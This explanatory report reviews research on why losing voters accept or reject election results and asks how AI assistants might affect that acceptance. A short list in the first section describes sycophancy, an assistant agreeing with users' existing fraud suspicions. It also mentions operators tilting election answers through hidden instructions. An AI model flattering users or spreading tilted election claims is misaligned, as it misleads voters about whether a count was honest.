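# Could AI assistants strengthen or erode acceptance of election outcomes?

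## What does it mean to accept an election result, and where could an AI assistant come in?

Every competitive election leaves a large share of the public with a government it voted against. Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for these voters' willingness to accept the result and the winner's right to govern. Voters learn about results and accusations of cheating from the news, politicians, friends and social media. Many now also ask AI assistants, either chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok or the AI answers in search engines. Whether the replies make losers more or less willing to accept defeat depends partly on what counts as acceptance, and researchers have measured several different things under that name.

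### Why democracies need losers to consent

*Losers' Consent* (Anderson, Blais, Bowler, Donovan and Listhaug, 2005) makes the standard argument. Elections exist to produce unequal outcomes, so somebody has to lose. Winners have good reason to support a system that has just given them power. Losers have less reason, and if too many of them refuse to accept the result, the regime works badly and may not survive. Losers therefore have to accept the decision and then, in the book's phrase, "play again next time".

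*Winners' Restraint or Affective Majoritarianism?* (Tomic, Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) describes losers' consent as accepting the result, recognising the new government's right to carry out its policies, and obeying those policies. Losers who withhold consent may defy the government's laws, block the transfer of power or revolt. Supporters of defeated presidents stormed the legislature in the United States in January 2021 and in Brazil in January 2023. Losers can consent while still disliking and opposing the winner. They can also challenge the result in court before accepting it, and a candidate who demands a recount, loses it and concedes has consented.

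In *Restoring Losers' Consent*, a paper for the American think tank R Street Institute, Matt Germer argues that losers accept defeat when their loyalty to the constitutional order outweighs their unhappiness with the outcome. They also have a more selfish reason to accept it, since they may win next time. Tomic and colleagues compare regular elections to an insurance policy against abuse by whoever is in power now. That insurance is worthless to someone who thinks the other side fixes the count, because they don't expect a fair chance at the next election. Nadeau and Blais (1993) had already argued in *Accepting the Election Outcome* that support for a regime after an election depends on a widespread belief that the contest ended legitimately.

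Anderson and his co-authors tested their ideas on surveys from 1999 and 2000 in 18 old democracies and 15 post-Communist ones. Losers expressed less support than winners on every dimension, including belief in the core principles of democracy, according to *Losers’ Consent*, a summary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo. The team also proposed that defeat does more damage in new democracies, where losers have not yet learned to lose.

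### Four things that surveys blur

Most of the research since then has asked people how satisfied they are with the way democracy works in their country, not whether they accept a result. Winners and losers answer differently under both majoritarian and proportional voting systems, but Eck and Paulis (2025), in *Defending the Status Quo or Seeking Change?*, point out that researchers know surprisingly little about what this winner–loser gap leads to. In their survey of 13 European democracies, losers were keener than winners on referendums, so people who were unhappy with how democracy had treated them wanted more voting. Satisfaction also reflects the economy and opinions of the government, which have little to do with whether the count was honest.

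A closer measure is election confidence, meaning how sure a person is that officials count votes accurately, or will do so, although the wording of the question varies a lot. The World Values Survey, a long-running international study, asks how much confidence people have in "elections", among many other institutions. Donovan and Bowler (2026), in *Causes and Consequences of Confidence in Democratic Elections*, doubt that anyone knows exactly what the answers mean. In Germany, 76% expressed confidence in elections, while 95% said that officials usually count votes fairly; in the United States, the figures were 41% and 78%. At least a third of Americans therefore thought the count was usually fair but had little confidence in elections. One reason may be money, since 65% of Americans said that rich people often buy elections. People with low confidence in elections also tend to have low confidence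 in banks, universities and charities, so the question partly measures general disaffection.

A third question is whether a person recognises the winner. Nadeau, Bélanger and Atikcan asked about this in the first week of July 2016, after the Brexit referendum. They asked 1,514 people whether the government should accept the result and leave the European Union, or reject it and hold a second vote. The conventional measure, satisfaction with democracy, showed roughly the expected gap, with 52% of winners satisfied and 45% of losers. But 57% of losers who accepted the result were satisfied, a higher share than among winners, compared with 37% of losers who refused it. (If those two groups make up all the losers, the averages imply that roughly two in five accepted.) Asking directly about acceptance therefore revealed a twenty-point gap among losers that the comparison with winners had hidden.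 A referendum is an unusual case, though, because no next vote is scheduled, and a person could want a second vote without thinking the first one illegitimate.

Recognition can also fall quickly. Germer cites polls taken after two US presidential elections. After the 2016 election, 23% of losing voters said Donald Trump was not the legitimate president. Straight after the 2020 election, 77% of Republicans said Joe Biden's victory was illegitimate.

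Refusing to recognise a winner is very different from protesting in the street, so Blais, Bol and Plescia (2026), in *What Electoral Outcomes Foster Electoral Consent and Dissent?*, asked Germans about acceptance and protest separately. Strong feeling alone does not seem to move people from refusal to action. In *Angry losers?*, Lawall, Michalaki and Tsakiris (2026) ran two experiments on American partisans whose party had just lost, 705 of them around the 2022 midterms and 1,077 Democrats after the 2024 presidential election. Some read a news item about the defeat that included angry or worried reactions from other citizens, then wrote about their own feelings. This made them angrier and more worried, but no more favourable to political violence or to breaking democratic norms. The researchers planned their samples to detect effects of about a fifth of a standard deviation, so they could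 have missed smaller ones, and reading one news item is mild exposure compared with hearing a party leader allege theft for weeks.

Austria in 2024 shows how much the measures can differ among the same voters. The Freedom Party (FPÖ), a populist radical-right party, came first with 28.8% of the vote, and 85% of its voters regarded it as the winner. The share of them satisfied with democracy nevertheless fell from 33% to 29%, and then to 21% once the other parties had formed a government without it. In *When Populists Win but Are Excluded From Power*, Partheymüller and Kritzinger (2026) measured satisfaction, belief in the election's integrity and willingness to accept unwelcome outcomes separately. Just after the vote, FPÖ voters who doubted the election's integrity were more likely to become dissatisfied, while willingness to accept unwelcome outcomes made no detectable difference. When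 the coalition talks ended, satisfied voters who were more willing to accept such outcomes were less likely to become dissatisfied.

### What losing changes and what it leaves alone

Tomic and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to separate disappointment from weaker commitment to democracy. They used surveys from 35 national elections in 30 democracies between 2016 and 2021. On five-point scales, respondents rated their satisfaction with democracy and their agreement with two statements about norms: that a strong leader is good even if he bends the rules to get things done, and that what the majority wants should win out every time, even when it overrides minority rights.

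Winners were 0.33 points more satisfied than losers. Part of this gap came from party size, because people who vote for large parties tend to be more satisfied anyway. With party size held constant, the gap shrank to 0.19 points. The gap on each of the two norms was then only about 0.06 points, with winners slightly more willing to endorse unchecked majorities and rule-bending leaders. Hostility between parties widened only the satisfaction gap, although the researchers had expected it to widen all three. That gap grew from almost nothing among people with mild feelings to about half a point among the most hostile, mainly because hostile losers were so dissatisfied.

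People who vote for losing parties may already differ from other voters, so the team added two quasi-experiments in which news of the outcome arrived while interviews were under way. In New Zealand's 2017 election, the National Party came first and looked set to govern, but a smaller party, New Zealand First, unexpectedly chose Labour instead. Before the announcement, National and Labour voters were equally satisfied with democracy. Afterwards, National voters' satisfaction was 0.30 points lower, while Labour voters' satisfaction had not changed. National voters supported both norms as much as before, but Labour voters became somewhat more accepting of a leader who bends the rules. In Chile in 2021, Gabriel Boric's victory in the presidential run-off raised his voters' trust in government by 0.63 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Trust among his opponent's voters did not change, and neither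 group changed its view of democratic norms.

This fits poorly with Anderson and his co-authors' finding that losers scored lower even on core principles. The most likely explanation is that the two teams asked different people different things. In the older data, 15 of the 33 countries had left Communism only about a decade earlier. Tomic and colleagues worked mostly with established democracies in Europe and the Americas, and they warn against applying their results elsewhere.

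A larger limit is that neither norm is the same as accepting a particular result. The item about strong leaders mostly tests whether winners will restrain themselves. And a voter who believes that officials falsified the count can agree that majorities should rule, that minorities need protection and that leaders must obey the law, and reject the winner for those very reasons. Sound democratic principles do not protect a country against a false belief about what happened on election night, and may even motivate people to act on it.

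A study that measures only trust can mislead in either direction. A drop in satisfaction after a defeat is mostly ordinary disappointment, and does not show that losers have turned against elections. If a conversation with an AI assistant raises election confidence by several points, it may have changed only opinions about the count. The Brexit figures suggest that trust and recognition are correlated to some extent, but researchers who want to claim an effect on consent need to ask about it directly.

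### Believing a result and deserving belief

All four measures describe what people think or would do, but not whether those people are right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) makes a similar distinction between two senses of legitimacy. In the descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, a government is legitimate if the people under it believe that it is. In the normative sense, it is legitimate if its power meets some standard of justification, whatever people believe. The political theorist David Beetham objected to the purely descriptive view, arguing that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, and not merely because people believe it is legitimate.

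The descriptive question is whether losers accept an election result, and the normative one is whether they should because the election was free, fair and honestly counted. The answers are only loosely related. Across 38 democracies, Donovan and Bowler found a correlation of 0.47 between public confidence in elections and experts' ratings of electoral integrity. The ratings therefore explain less than a quarter of the variation in confidence between countries, and the relationship weakens in analyses that include every country in the survey.

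A democracy needs its losers to accept a result firmly when the evidence shows the count was sound, and to doubt it when the evidence shows otherwise. Higher trust is therefore not a success in itself. An assistant that persuaded every user to accept every official result would help governments that steal elections.

### What an assistant does with a question about an election

An AI assistant is built on a language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to write replies. When someone asks who won an election, the model receives the question, the conversation so far and, usually, instructions from the service's operator that the user does not see. It can answer from what it learned in training, which may have ended before the election, or search the web and write an answer from the pages it finds.

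AI companies have been pushing their products towards current sources. Anthropic tested two Claude models on more than 600 questions about the 2026 US midterms, and they ran a web search 92% and 95% of the time, though searching does not guarantee a correct answer. OpenAI (2024) described safeguards for directing ChatGPT's users to reliable outside sources. By October 2026, ChatGPT itself showed information on registration, deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles it with state and local officials, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (2026) reported that OpenAI had arranged to use the Associated Press for results in the United States and Brazil.

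These arrangements suit the practical questions that OpenAI says people ask, such as how to register or where to find official results. "Was it stolen?" is harder to handle, because a person who types it the morning after their side loses may be asking about procedure, repeating an accusation and venting at once.

An assistant could influence acceptance by several routes, and each acts first on what the user believes about the election:

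- Explaining procedures. Many suspicions begin with a true observation that looks sinister to someone who does not know the rules, such as a lead that disappears overnight because officials counted the postal votes last. An assistant can explain this for the user's own district at the moment the doubt arises.
- Answering fraud claims. It can address the specific allegation a user has heard, and keep going when the user objects, which a leaflet or a fact-check cannot do.
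- Agreeing with the user. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people like to hear that they are right. The resulting tendency to agree with what a user already believes, called sycophancy, could turn a vague suspicion into a confident one.
- Making mistakes. A wrong deadline can cost someone a vote, and a wrong statement about who won, or about how a count works, can look like evidence of a cover-up.
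- Following its owner or operator. Whoever trains the model or writes its hidden instructions can tilt the answers about an election for a very large number of users at once, in favour of a false accusation or of a false result.

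## What makes losing voters accept or reject a result?

An AI assistant acts mainly on what people believe, but losing voters also have other reasons to reject a result, such as anger, the coming loss of policies they wanted, or strong dislike of the winners. How much an assistant could change therefore depends on how much of the resistance comes from beliefs about the election rather than from the defeat itself. MIT Election Lab's *Voter Confidence*, an overview of American research, reports that the strongest influence on a person's confidence is whether their candidate won, however surveys word the question, which is discouraging.

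### The pain of losing and the price of losing

Committed supporters feel their party's defeat as their own, much as sports fans do. One explanation for the winner–loser gap is that their anger and disappointment also lower their opinion of the system that produced the result. If that were the main cause, losers' satisfaction with democracy should fall sharply as soon as the result comes in.

In *Sore losers on election night?*, Bäckström (2025) looked for such a fall in 21 European elections between 2004 and 2021. Each happened to take place during interviewing for the European Social Survey, so he could compare people who answered just before the outcome became clear with people who answered just after. He found no drop among losers. With the full sample, he had a better than 99% chance of detecting a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, so a large immediate effect is unlikely. Winners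 who were interested in politics immediately became more satisfied, by about 0.6 points on a 0-to-10 scale.

When the government had changed hands, supporters of the outgoing government were still more satisfied than supporters of the new one over the first 30 days. The usual gap, with winners more satisfied than losers, took a few weeks to appear. When the government won re-election, that gap was present throughout and barely changed.

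Bäckström argues that losing voters decide what to think based on what they hear from politicians, partisan media and friends after the defeat, and that they find critical accounts more convincing. He did not test this directly, but he found that the views of winners and losers diverged much more among people who followed little news than among people who followed a lot. He takes this as a sign that less informed voters rely on cues from others. However, people who follow little news differ from those who follow a lot in many other ways, and most of these elections took place under proportional systems, where a single defeat matters less than in the United States.

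Other evidence also suggests that emotion alone has little effect. In the American experiments by Lawall and colleagues, partisans who became angrier about a defeat did not become more supportive of political violence. Singh, Fournier and Roy (2026) used the Super Bowl, the football World Cup and *The Lion King* to study whether feelings from outside politics affect satisfaction with democracy, and found little sign that they do.

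Losers also face several years of policies they did not want. This burden lasts much longer than a bad mood, and it seems to have grown. *The development of the winner-loser gap* (Dawson, 2026) combined 1.24 million survey responses from 92 democracies between 1995 and 2024. The gap in satisfaction between winners and losers grew from 5.5 to 10.3 points on a 100-point scale, as losers' satisfaction fell while winners' stayed roughly level on average.

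Dawson argues that independent courts, civil liberties and other checks limit what a winner can do to the people who voted against it, so losing can do those voters more harm when the checks weaken. He estimates that the decline of democratic institutions within countries accounts for 27% of the growth in the gap, with a margin of error from 15% to 47%. Rising polarisation accounts for 17%, but the margin runs from below zero to 57%, so it may have contributed nothing. The polarisation estimate is less reliable than it looks because Dawson had to measure polarisation by country rather than by person, and most of his surveys took place far from an election, when feelings had cooled.

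The average also combines very different national trends. In the United Kingdom the gap grew because losers became less satisfied, and in Poland it grew because winners became more satisfied. In the United States both groups became less satisfied, but winners' satisfaction fell slightly faster, so the gap shrank a little.

If Dawson is right about institutions, losers' discontent is partly a reasonable response to a real change. People whose government has weakened the courts have more to fear from losing than before, and better information would confirm that.

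### Rules that soften defeat, and losing again and again

Electoral rules also affect how much voters lose when their side is defeated. Proportional systems usually produce coalitions, which limit how far policy swings from one government to the next. Researchers have repeatedly found smaller winner–loser gaps under these systems. The gap also tends to be smaller where parliament and the executive share power more evenly. *Explaining partisan gaps in satisfaction with democracy after contentious elections* lists conditions that earlier researchers found to widen the gap, most of which exist in the United States: majoritarian rules, a presidential system, narrow margins, income inequality, ideological extremes and polarised news coverage.

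If losers consent partly because they may win next time, repeated defeat should weaken their consent. Dawson found that the gap grew most in countries where governments seldom change. However, he surveyed different people each time, so his data cannot show whether a particular voter grows more dissatisfied with each loss. Much the same people have probably lost successive elections in Hungary, Turkey and South Africa, whereas American parties have regularly alternated in power. Weak institutions can also help a government stay in power, which makes it hard to tell whether losers in such countries are reacting to their defeats or to what the government has done between elections.

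### Dislike of the winner

The large German survey by Blais and colleagues shows how strongly people react to which party wins. In March 2024 they showed 5,370 adults five imaginary election results each. Each result listed seven parties' seats in parliament, the governing coalition, each partner's share of cabinet posts and the chancellor's party. A computer drew the seat shares at random, within ten points of recent polls, then formed a majority coalition from randomly chosen parties. Respondents rated how acceptable they found each outcome, from 0 to 10. Those who rated it below 5 also rated how likely they would be to join a protest contesting it. The researchers scored everyone else as 0 on protest.

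Respondents rated their acceptance below the midpoint for 55% of the outcomes. They rated it zero for 29% of outcomes and ten for only 9%. They rated their likelihood of protesting above the midpoint for 23% of outcomes and at the maximum for 13%.

The party voters disliked most had the largest influence. When its share of cabinet posts rose from nothing to half, acceptance fell by 2.2 points and the likelihood of protest rose by 2.1. The same rise for their favourite party increased acceptance by only 0.69 points and reduced protest by 0.39. The team had predicted that liking would matter more than disliking. The two parties' effects on acceptance were closer in size for the chancellorship. Acceptance rose by 1.4 points if the favourite party held the office and fell by about 1 point if the most disliked party did. The disliked party still had the larger effect on protest.

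It made little or no difference how many parties sat in parliament or government, whether the largest party governed, or whether Germany had had that coalition before. Seats in parliament also had little influence once respondents knew who was in the cabinet.

Reactions to one party, the radical-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), account for much of the averages. Just over half the respondents disliked the AfD most, and Greens supporters reacted to it far more strongly than AfD supporters reacted to the Greens. With the AfD in government, Greens supporters' acceptance fell from 5.5 to 2.5, and their likelihood of protest rose from 1.4 to almost 5. AfD supporters disliked the Greens most, but their acceptance fell only from 5.0 to 4.4 when the Greens governed.

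Someone who gives a coalition zero out of ten may mean only that they would hate it, not that they would refuse to accept it, just as people call a rent increase unacceptable and then pay it. Blais and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may understand "accept" in different ways, so they also asked about protest, and their figures support this concern. Only people who had rejected an outcome could register any willingness to protest, so the 23% and the 55% together imply that about four in ten rejected outcomes would draw a likely protest. Among the rejected outcomes, the correlation between the acceptance and protest ratings was only −0.26.

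Protest is also an imperfect measure of refusal to accept a result. A person can march against a new coalition, obey its laws and vote against it four years later. Others might protest because they believe the new government threatens democracy, but the survey did not ask why. It also gave respondents no reason to suspect the count, so it cannot show how they would weigh a dishonest procedure against a winner they hated. AfD supporters gave the highest acceptance ratings of any group, even though research on real elections, summarised by Donovan and Bowler, suggests that the party's voters are relatively likely to see fraud.

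The 55% figure therefore overstates refusal, probably by a lot. And if the ratings mostly measure dislike, it is not very surprising that feelings about a disliked party drive them. But protest, which takes more effort than giving a low rating, follows the same pattern, and this supports the main finding. Hostility to the winner seems to influence losers more than affection for the party that lost.

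### Surprise, and coming first without governing

Voters who felt sure of victory may blame cheating when they lose, but there is little evidence that surprise itself causes doubt. Satisfaction fell among New Zealand's National Party voters in 2017 after Labour unexpectedly came to power, which fits the idea. Donovan and Bowler report a study by Mello and Jurado of Brazil's 2022 presidential election, in which supporters of Jair Bolsonaro who expected to lose had less confidence in the election. This fits the idea poorly, because these voters had doubts without being surprised. Doubt could also cause the expectation of defeat, since someone who believes that the voting machines are rigged will expect to lose.

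Austria is an example of disappointed expectations. After the Freedom Party (FPÖ) won the most votes in September 2024, all the other parties ruled out working with its leader, Herbert Kickl. Three of them tried to form a coalition, but their talks collapsed in January 2025. The FPÖ then negotiated with the centre-right People's Party, but those talks failed too. The first three parties reached an agreement in March, almost half a year after the vote.

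Partheymüller and Kritzinger surveyed the same voters throughout. Just after the election, FPÖ voters who expected a coalition with the People's Party were more likely to move from dissatisfaction to satisfaction. By the end, only 21% of FPÖ voters still saw their party as a winner, down from 85%, while 45% saw it as the loser of the negotiations. Those who thought it unfair to exclude the largest party were more likely to become dissatisfied. Each point lower on the researchers' fairness index raised the chance by about 11 percentage points, but that estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 168 people who had still been satisfied after the election.

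No general rule gives the largest party a right to govern, and Austria's largest party had been left out of government before. In 1999 the Social Democrats won the most votes but ended up in opposition, while the third-placed People's Party took the chancellorship in a coalition with the second-placed FPÖ. The FPÖ was in that government only because the largest party was excluded, yet twenty-five years later many of its voters regarded a similar arrangement as undemocratic. The German respondents, judging imaginary elections, hardly cared whether the largest party governed, so people may believe it should govern mostly when that would help their own side.

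### Does a well-run election reassure losers?

Losing voters do not judge election procedures neutrally, so better procedures may not be enough to satisfy them. In his dissertation *Politics As Sport* (2016), Daniller compares voters to rival fans who watch the same match and reach opposite conclusions about the referee. He argues that judgements of an election's fairness depend to a worrying degree on who won.

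Ritter (2026) makes the most hopeful case in *County Election Administration Promotes Voter Confidence in US Elections for Election Losers*. American counties do most of the work of running elections, and Ritter scored more than 3,000 of them from 0 to 100 on 19 indicators, such as rejected postal ballots, waiting times and audits. He then matched the scores to surveys from five election years between 2012 and 2022. In the worst-run counties, losers were much less likely than winners to be very confident that officials had counted their own vote as intended. In the best-run counties, there was no such difference.

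| Share very confident in the count | Worst-run counties: losers | Worst-run counties: winners | Best-run counties: losers | Best-run counties: winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own vote (presidential election) | 61% | 73% | 73% | 70% |
| County's votes (Senate election) | 52% | 68% | about 60% | about 60% |
| State's votes (presidential election) | 43% | 56% | about 47% | about 47% |
| State's votes (Senate election) | 43% | 64% | 45% | 50% |

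The gap between winners and losers does narrow in these figures, but only partly because losers gained confidence. Losers gained 12 points of confidence in their own vote. They gained only two to four points of confidence in the state's count, where most of the gap closed because winners became less confident. Ritter speculates that winners dislike well-run elections because wider access threatens their dominance. The figures also compare the two ends of the scale, while most counties lie much closer to the middle.

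Ritter's definition of a winner is also a problem. He counts people as presidential winners if their party carried their state, whoever won the country, and he uses the last presidential election before the survey year. People who answered after the 2020 vote are therefore sorted by how their state voted in 2016. This produces the odd result that "winners" trust the national count less than "losers", by 24% to 32%. The finding about a person's own vote is plausible, since voters see their polling place for themselves, but it needs to be tested again with a better definition of a winner.

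*Partisanship and the Gender Gap in Perceptions of Election Integrity* (DeRagon and Tolbert, 2026) gives less support to the idea that how well elections are run matters. It combines a survey of about 50,000 Americans after the 2024 election with a score for how well each state runs elections. People in better-run states were slightly more likely to call US elections fair, but the link was weak enough that chance might explain it. The score had no detectable relationship with whether people thought their own state and local governments had run a fair election, where the link should have been clearest. However, the model also adjusts separately for every state, which leaves very little for a state-level score to explain, so these results are poor evidence either way.

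They also found that among Democrats, who had just lost, women were 16 points less likely than men to call US elections fair. Among Republicans, who had won, the difference was 5 points. Men and women vote at the same polling places, so the quality of election administration can hardly explain this. DeRagon and Tolbert suspect that women's stronger attachment to their party makes defeat harder to accept. Adjusting for differences in political knowledge reduced the overall gap between men and women only from 10 points to 8.

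Earlier research is divided on whether well-run elections increase trust. Bowler and colleagues found in 2015 that Americans were more likely to think elections fair if their state ran them well. Bowler and Donovan's 2024 study of the 2020 election found little relationship between how well a state ran its election and belief that the count was accurate. DeRagon and Tolbert attribute this to partisan claims that the election was flawed, which outweighed other influences. Good administration may reassure people but lose much of its effect once a political leader alleges theft.

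Losers' perceptions of an election are more strongly associated with their response to the result than officials' actions are. *Explaining partisan gaps in satisfaction with democracy after contentious elections* finds that perceptions of legitimacy can close the gap in satisfaction between winners and losers, and the Austrian results on trust in the election's integrity suggest the same. Neither finding shows that raising trust would make losers more satisfied, because dissatisfaction may itself lead them to judge the election unfair.

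### When the losing candidate concedes

A concession should carry unusual weight with losing voters because it comes from the person with the most reason to dispute the result, but there is very little direct evidence that it does. Richer, a former county recorder in Maricopa County, Arizona, notes that Americans' confidence in election administration rose significantly after 2024. He suggests that Kamala Harris's quick concession, the absence of widespread fraud claims from Donald Trump, and election officials' efforts to build trust may have contributed. One election is not enough to separate these effects, and Republicans also had reason to feel reassured because Trump won.

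Trust in elections held up well among Harris's supporters after she lost. DeRagon and Tolbert found that Democrats were still more likely than Republicans to call US elections fair. But Democrats had also been the more trusting party in the preceding years, and nobody knows what they would have said if Harris had refused to concede.

Bäckström's results give some indirect support for this, because a gap that opens over several weeks leaves time for politicians to influence it. Politicians rarely all reassure their followers. Senninger and colleagues (2023) found that even in Denmark, losing candidates expressed more concern about the fairness of elections than winners did. Concessions probably affect supporters, but no one has measured how much.

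### Which of these causes could information change?

Information cannot give losers the policies they voted for, change the electoral system or undo a run of defeats. It may even make the loss feel worse, since an accurate account of the new government's plans will usually give its opponents more to dislike. Hostility to the winner is nearly as hard to reduce with information. Some of it may come from exaggerated beliefs about what the other party intends, which someone could correct, but the German ratings do not show how much of it does. Anger fades on its own, although a person who is still angry may not be willing to listen to an explanation.

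Beliefs about the procedure are the most promising target. A voter can learn how officials check ballots, or that coming first in a proportional system does not guarantee a place in government. Information can also change expectations, particularly before the vote, because voters who know the race is close have less reason to find defeat suspicious. Informing voters cannot make a candidate concede, but it can ensure that supporters hear about a concession. The gap in Europe opens slowly, which suggests that there are some weeks in which any of this could make a difference.

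Correcting a false accusation does more to help losing voters accept a result if the accusation is what made them feel robbed. Some losers hear a specific accusation from a politician they trust and conclude that their side was robbed. If they learn that the accusation is false, they lose their main reason for rejecting the result. Others feel robbed from the start and look for evidence afterward, so they can replace each accusation that fails with another. Both kinds of voter give the same answers in a survey taken after the election, so researchers can tell them apart only by changing the belief in an experiment and then asking again about the result.

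## Is doubt about elections found mainly on one side of politics?

Supporters of any party trust an election less when they lose it. Some parties' supporters may also distrust elections more than others do, whether they win or lose. A single post-election poll cannot separate these two patterns, because one party has just won and the other has just lost. The United States has the best data for separating them, since both main parties won and lost national elections between 2020 and 2026 while pollsters kept asking about trust.

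### The American parties since 2020

After the 2020 presidential election, confidence in the national vote count rose from 61% to 88% among Donald Trump's opponents and fell from 56% to 28% among his supporters. NPR's *Trump initially accepted the midterm results* (2026) cites a similar poll by MIT's Election Data and Science Lab, in which only 22% of Republicans were confident in the count. Trump was also telling his supporters that the election had been stolen, so their fall in confidence was not an effect of losing alone, even though the two groups started about level and moved almost equally far in opposite directions.

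Democrats' trust in the vote count stayed high after Trump won in 2024. Just after the election, 82% of Republicans, 77% of Democrats and 73% of independents trusted the count, according to University of California San Diego figures reported in The Daily Beast's *Voter Trust in Elections Nosedives as Trump Ramps Up Attacks*. In DeRagon and Tolbert's survey, Democrats were still more likely than Republicans to call US elections fair, perhaps because some Republicans trusted the count in the election Trump had just won but remained suspicious of US elections in general.

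Trust then fell in every group, although neither party had lost another national election. UC San Diego's *Trust in Elections Declines across Party Lines Ahead of 2026 Midterms* (2026) describes a survey of 11,406 eligible voters between December 2025 and January 2026. Trust had fallen to 65% among Republicans, 64% among Democrats and 57% among independents. Some of the fall may come from asking voters about a future count instead of a finished one.

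Pew Research Center's *How confident are Americans in the midterm elections' fairness and accuracy?* (2026) has the longest series with constant wording. Pew asked people how confident they were that the coming November's elections would be fair and accurate. The table shows the share who were very or somewhat confident, grouped by which party held the presidency. Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

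| Date of survey | President's party | Other party |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Republicans: 75% | Democrats: 46% |
| August 2022 | Democrats: 81% | Republicans: 46% |
| July 2024 | Democrats: 77% | Republicans: 47% |
| July 2026 | Republicans: 55% | Democrats: 58% |

Until 2024, Republicans and Democrats followed almost the same pattern. Between 75% and 81% of people were confident when their own party held the White House, and 46% or 47% when it did not. But the April 2020 figure for Democrats may be unusually low, because 80% of them expected the pandemic to disrupt voting. The pattern broke in 2026, when Republicans had the presidency again but only 55% of them were confident, 20 points fewer than in Trump's first term.

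Other polls from 2026 also found that Democrats had lost confidence, but their results differ on how the parties compared. Less than a month before the midterms, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked registered voters whether votes would be counted accurately. AP's *Democrats' faith in election results is falling but exceeds Republicans'* (2026) reports that the share of Democrats with "a great deal" or "quite a bit" of confidence fell from 75% in 2022 to 55%. The share rose from 26% to 38% among Republicans and was 34% both times among independents. ABC News' *About 6 in 10 Americans are confident the election will be conducted* (2026) gives much higher figures from the same month, with 76% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans confident of an accurate count.

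The response options probably explain most of this difference. ABC's figure includes people who are "somewhat" confident, while AP's excludes people with only moderate confidence. Many Republicans seem to have been in that middle group, which makes them look trusting in ABC's poll and distrustful in AP's.

### What the polls after the 2026 midterms found

The Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November 2026. Between 9 and 15 November, Pew interviewed 7,692 people who said they had voted. *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration* (Van Green, 2026) presents the findings. The party figures, which the local news site FingerLakes1.com reported in *Pew survey finds 83% of voters say midterms were run well nationwide* (2026), are less reassuring than Van Green's title.

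| View of the midterms | Voted Democratic for the House | Voted Republican for the House |
|---|---|---|
| Elections nationwide were run well | 97% | 63% |
| Confident in the count of their own ballot | 98% | 81% |
| Confident in the national count of in-person votes | 97% | 76% |
| Confident in the national count of mail and absentee votes | 94% | 44% |

A journalist could accurately report either that 83% of all voters thought the elections were run well or that most Republicans lacked confidence in the count of mail-in votes. A UC San Diego poll reported by NPR could also be summarised in either way. Two-thirds of Americans thought the midterms were fair, but fewer than half of Republicans called them "free and fair", and 52% of Republicans trusted the count. Lauren Prather, who co-directs the university's election centre, warned that the overall figure hides the gap between the parties.

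Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. When Rasmussen Reports' *Election Integrity* asked about cheating, most Republicans suspected that it had affected the elections, but most voters overall did not.

The choice of baseline matters even more. That 52% is 30 points lower than Republicans' trust after their victory in 2024, and 30 points higher than in the MIT poll after their defeat in 2020. The change among Republicans was much smaller when measured from the weeks just before the vote. For its *Survey*, the States United Democracy Center, a group that works with state officials to protect elections, interviewed the same 1,222 people in late October and again in mid-November. The share who felt completely or fairly confident that American elections are free, fair and secure rose from 47% to 54% overall, and from 56% to 73% among Democrats. The share of Republicans with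 little or no confidence grew only from 34% to 39%.

So the 2026 defeat seems to have done little to reduce Republicans' trust. By the UC San Diego figures, 17 points of the 30-point drop had already happened by January, ten months before the election. This comparison is rough because the questions differ, but the pattern is unlike 2020, when confidence among Trump's supporters halved around the election.

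Distrust of postal voting hardly changed with election results. Among people who voted Republican for the House, 41% were confident in the mail count after the 2022 midterms, when their party won the chamber, and 44% were confident after it lost the chamber in 2026.

### How far apart the parties are after allowing for defeat

The fairest simple comparison is between each party's voters after a loss. In UC San Diego's polls, 77% of Democrats trusted the count after losing in 2024, and 52% of Republicans did after losing in 2026. Only the 2024 election was presidential, and much happened between the two. Still, the 25-point gap is large, and using MIT's 2020 figure for Republicans instead would more than double it.

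The two parties' supporters differ less when their own side wins, as both then overwhelmingly trust the national count. Thad Kousser, the election centre's other co-director, told NPR that in an ideal world trust would swing by only about ten points in either direction. Republicans' trust swung by three times that much between 2024 and 2026.

Republicans and Democrats tend to worry about different problems with elections, whoever is in power. In April 2026, Pew asked how well certain statements described American elections. Only 37% of Republicans thought "no ineligible voters are permitted to vote" described them well, compared with 79% of Democrats. For "no eligible voters are prevented from voting", the figures were 77% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats. Concern about ineligible people voting is therefore considerably more common among Republicans than concern about eligible people being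 prevented from voting is among Democrats. These views had barely changed since Pew first asked in 2018, through two changes of president.

### Brazil, Austria and Germany

Brazil is a cleaner test than the United States because the distrustful side had won the last election. Jair Bolsonaro, a right-wing populist, won the 2018 presidential election on the electronic voting machines he later attacked. He claimed that fraud had denied him an outright win in the first round that year. Statistical tests by outside researchers found no sign that anyone had manipulated Brazil's vote counts.

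Mello and Jurado, in *Following the Leader Against Democracy?* (2026), used a survey that questioned the same Brazilians up to five times between May and September 2022, before Bolsonaro lost to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. It began with 3,383 people and retained 2,426. In every round, fewer than 20% of Bolsonaro's supporters expressed complete trust in the voting machines, while trust was high among Lula's supporters. If losing the previous election were the main cause of distrust, Lula's supporters should have been the less trusting group, because Bolsonaro had won in 2018.

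Among Bolsonaro's supporters, trust in elections was also 23 percentage points lower for those who expected him to lose than for those who expected him to win or had no clear expectation. The difference remained after adjusting for age, education, income, religion, region and views of the economy. Expecting to lose may make a leader's accusation more appealing, but doubt about elections may also lead people to expect a loss.

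Mello and Jurado interviewed the same people repeatedly during the campaign, so they could compare each person with their own average. People came to trust the voting machines less when they switched to Bolsonaro. Fixed differences between the candidates' supporters, such as a lifelong suspicion of government, cannot explain this change. The comparison does not show which change came first, because people who began to doubt the machines might have moved towards the candidate who shared that doubt. Fewer than 5% of respondents identified with Bolsonaro's own party, so party loyalty cannot explain much of what his voters believed. Hostility to Lula's Workers' Party was far more common and could explain much of it.

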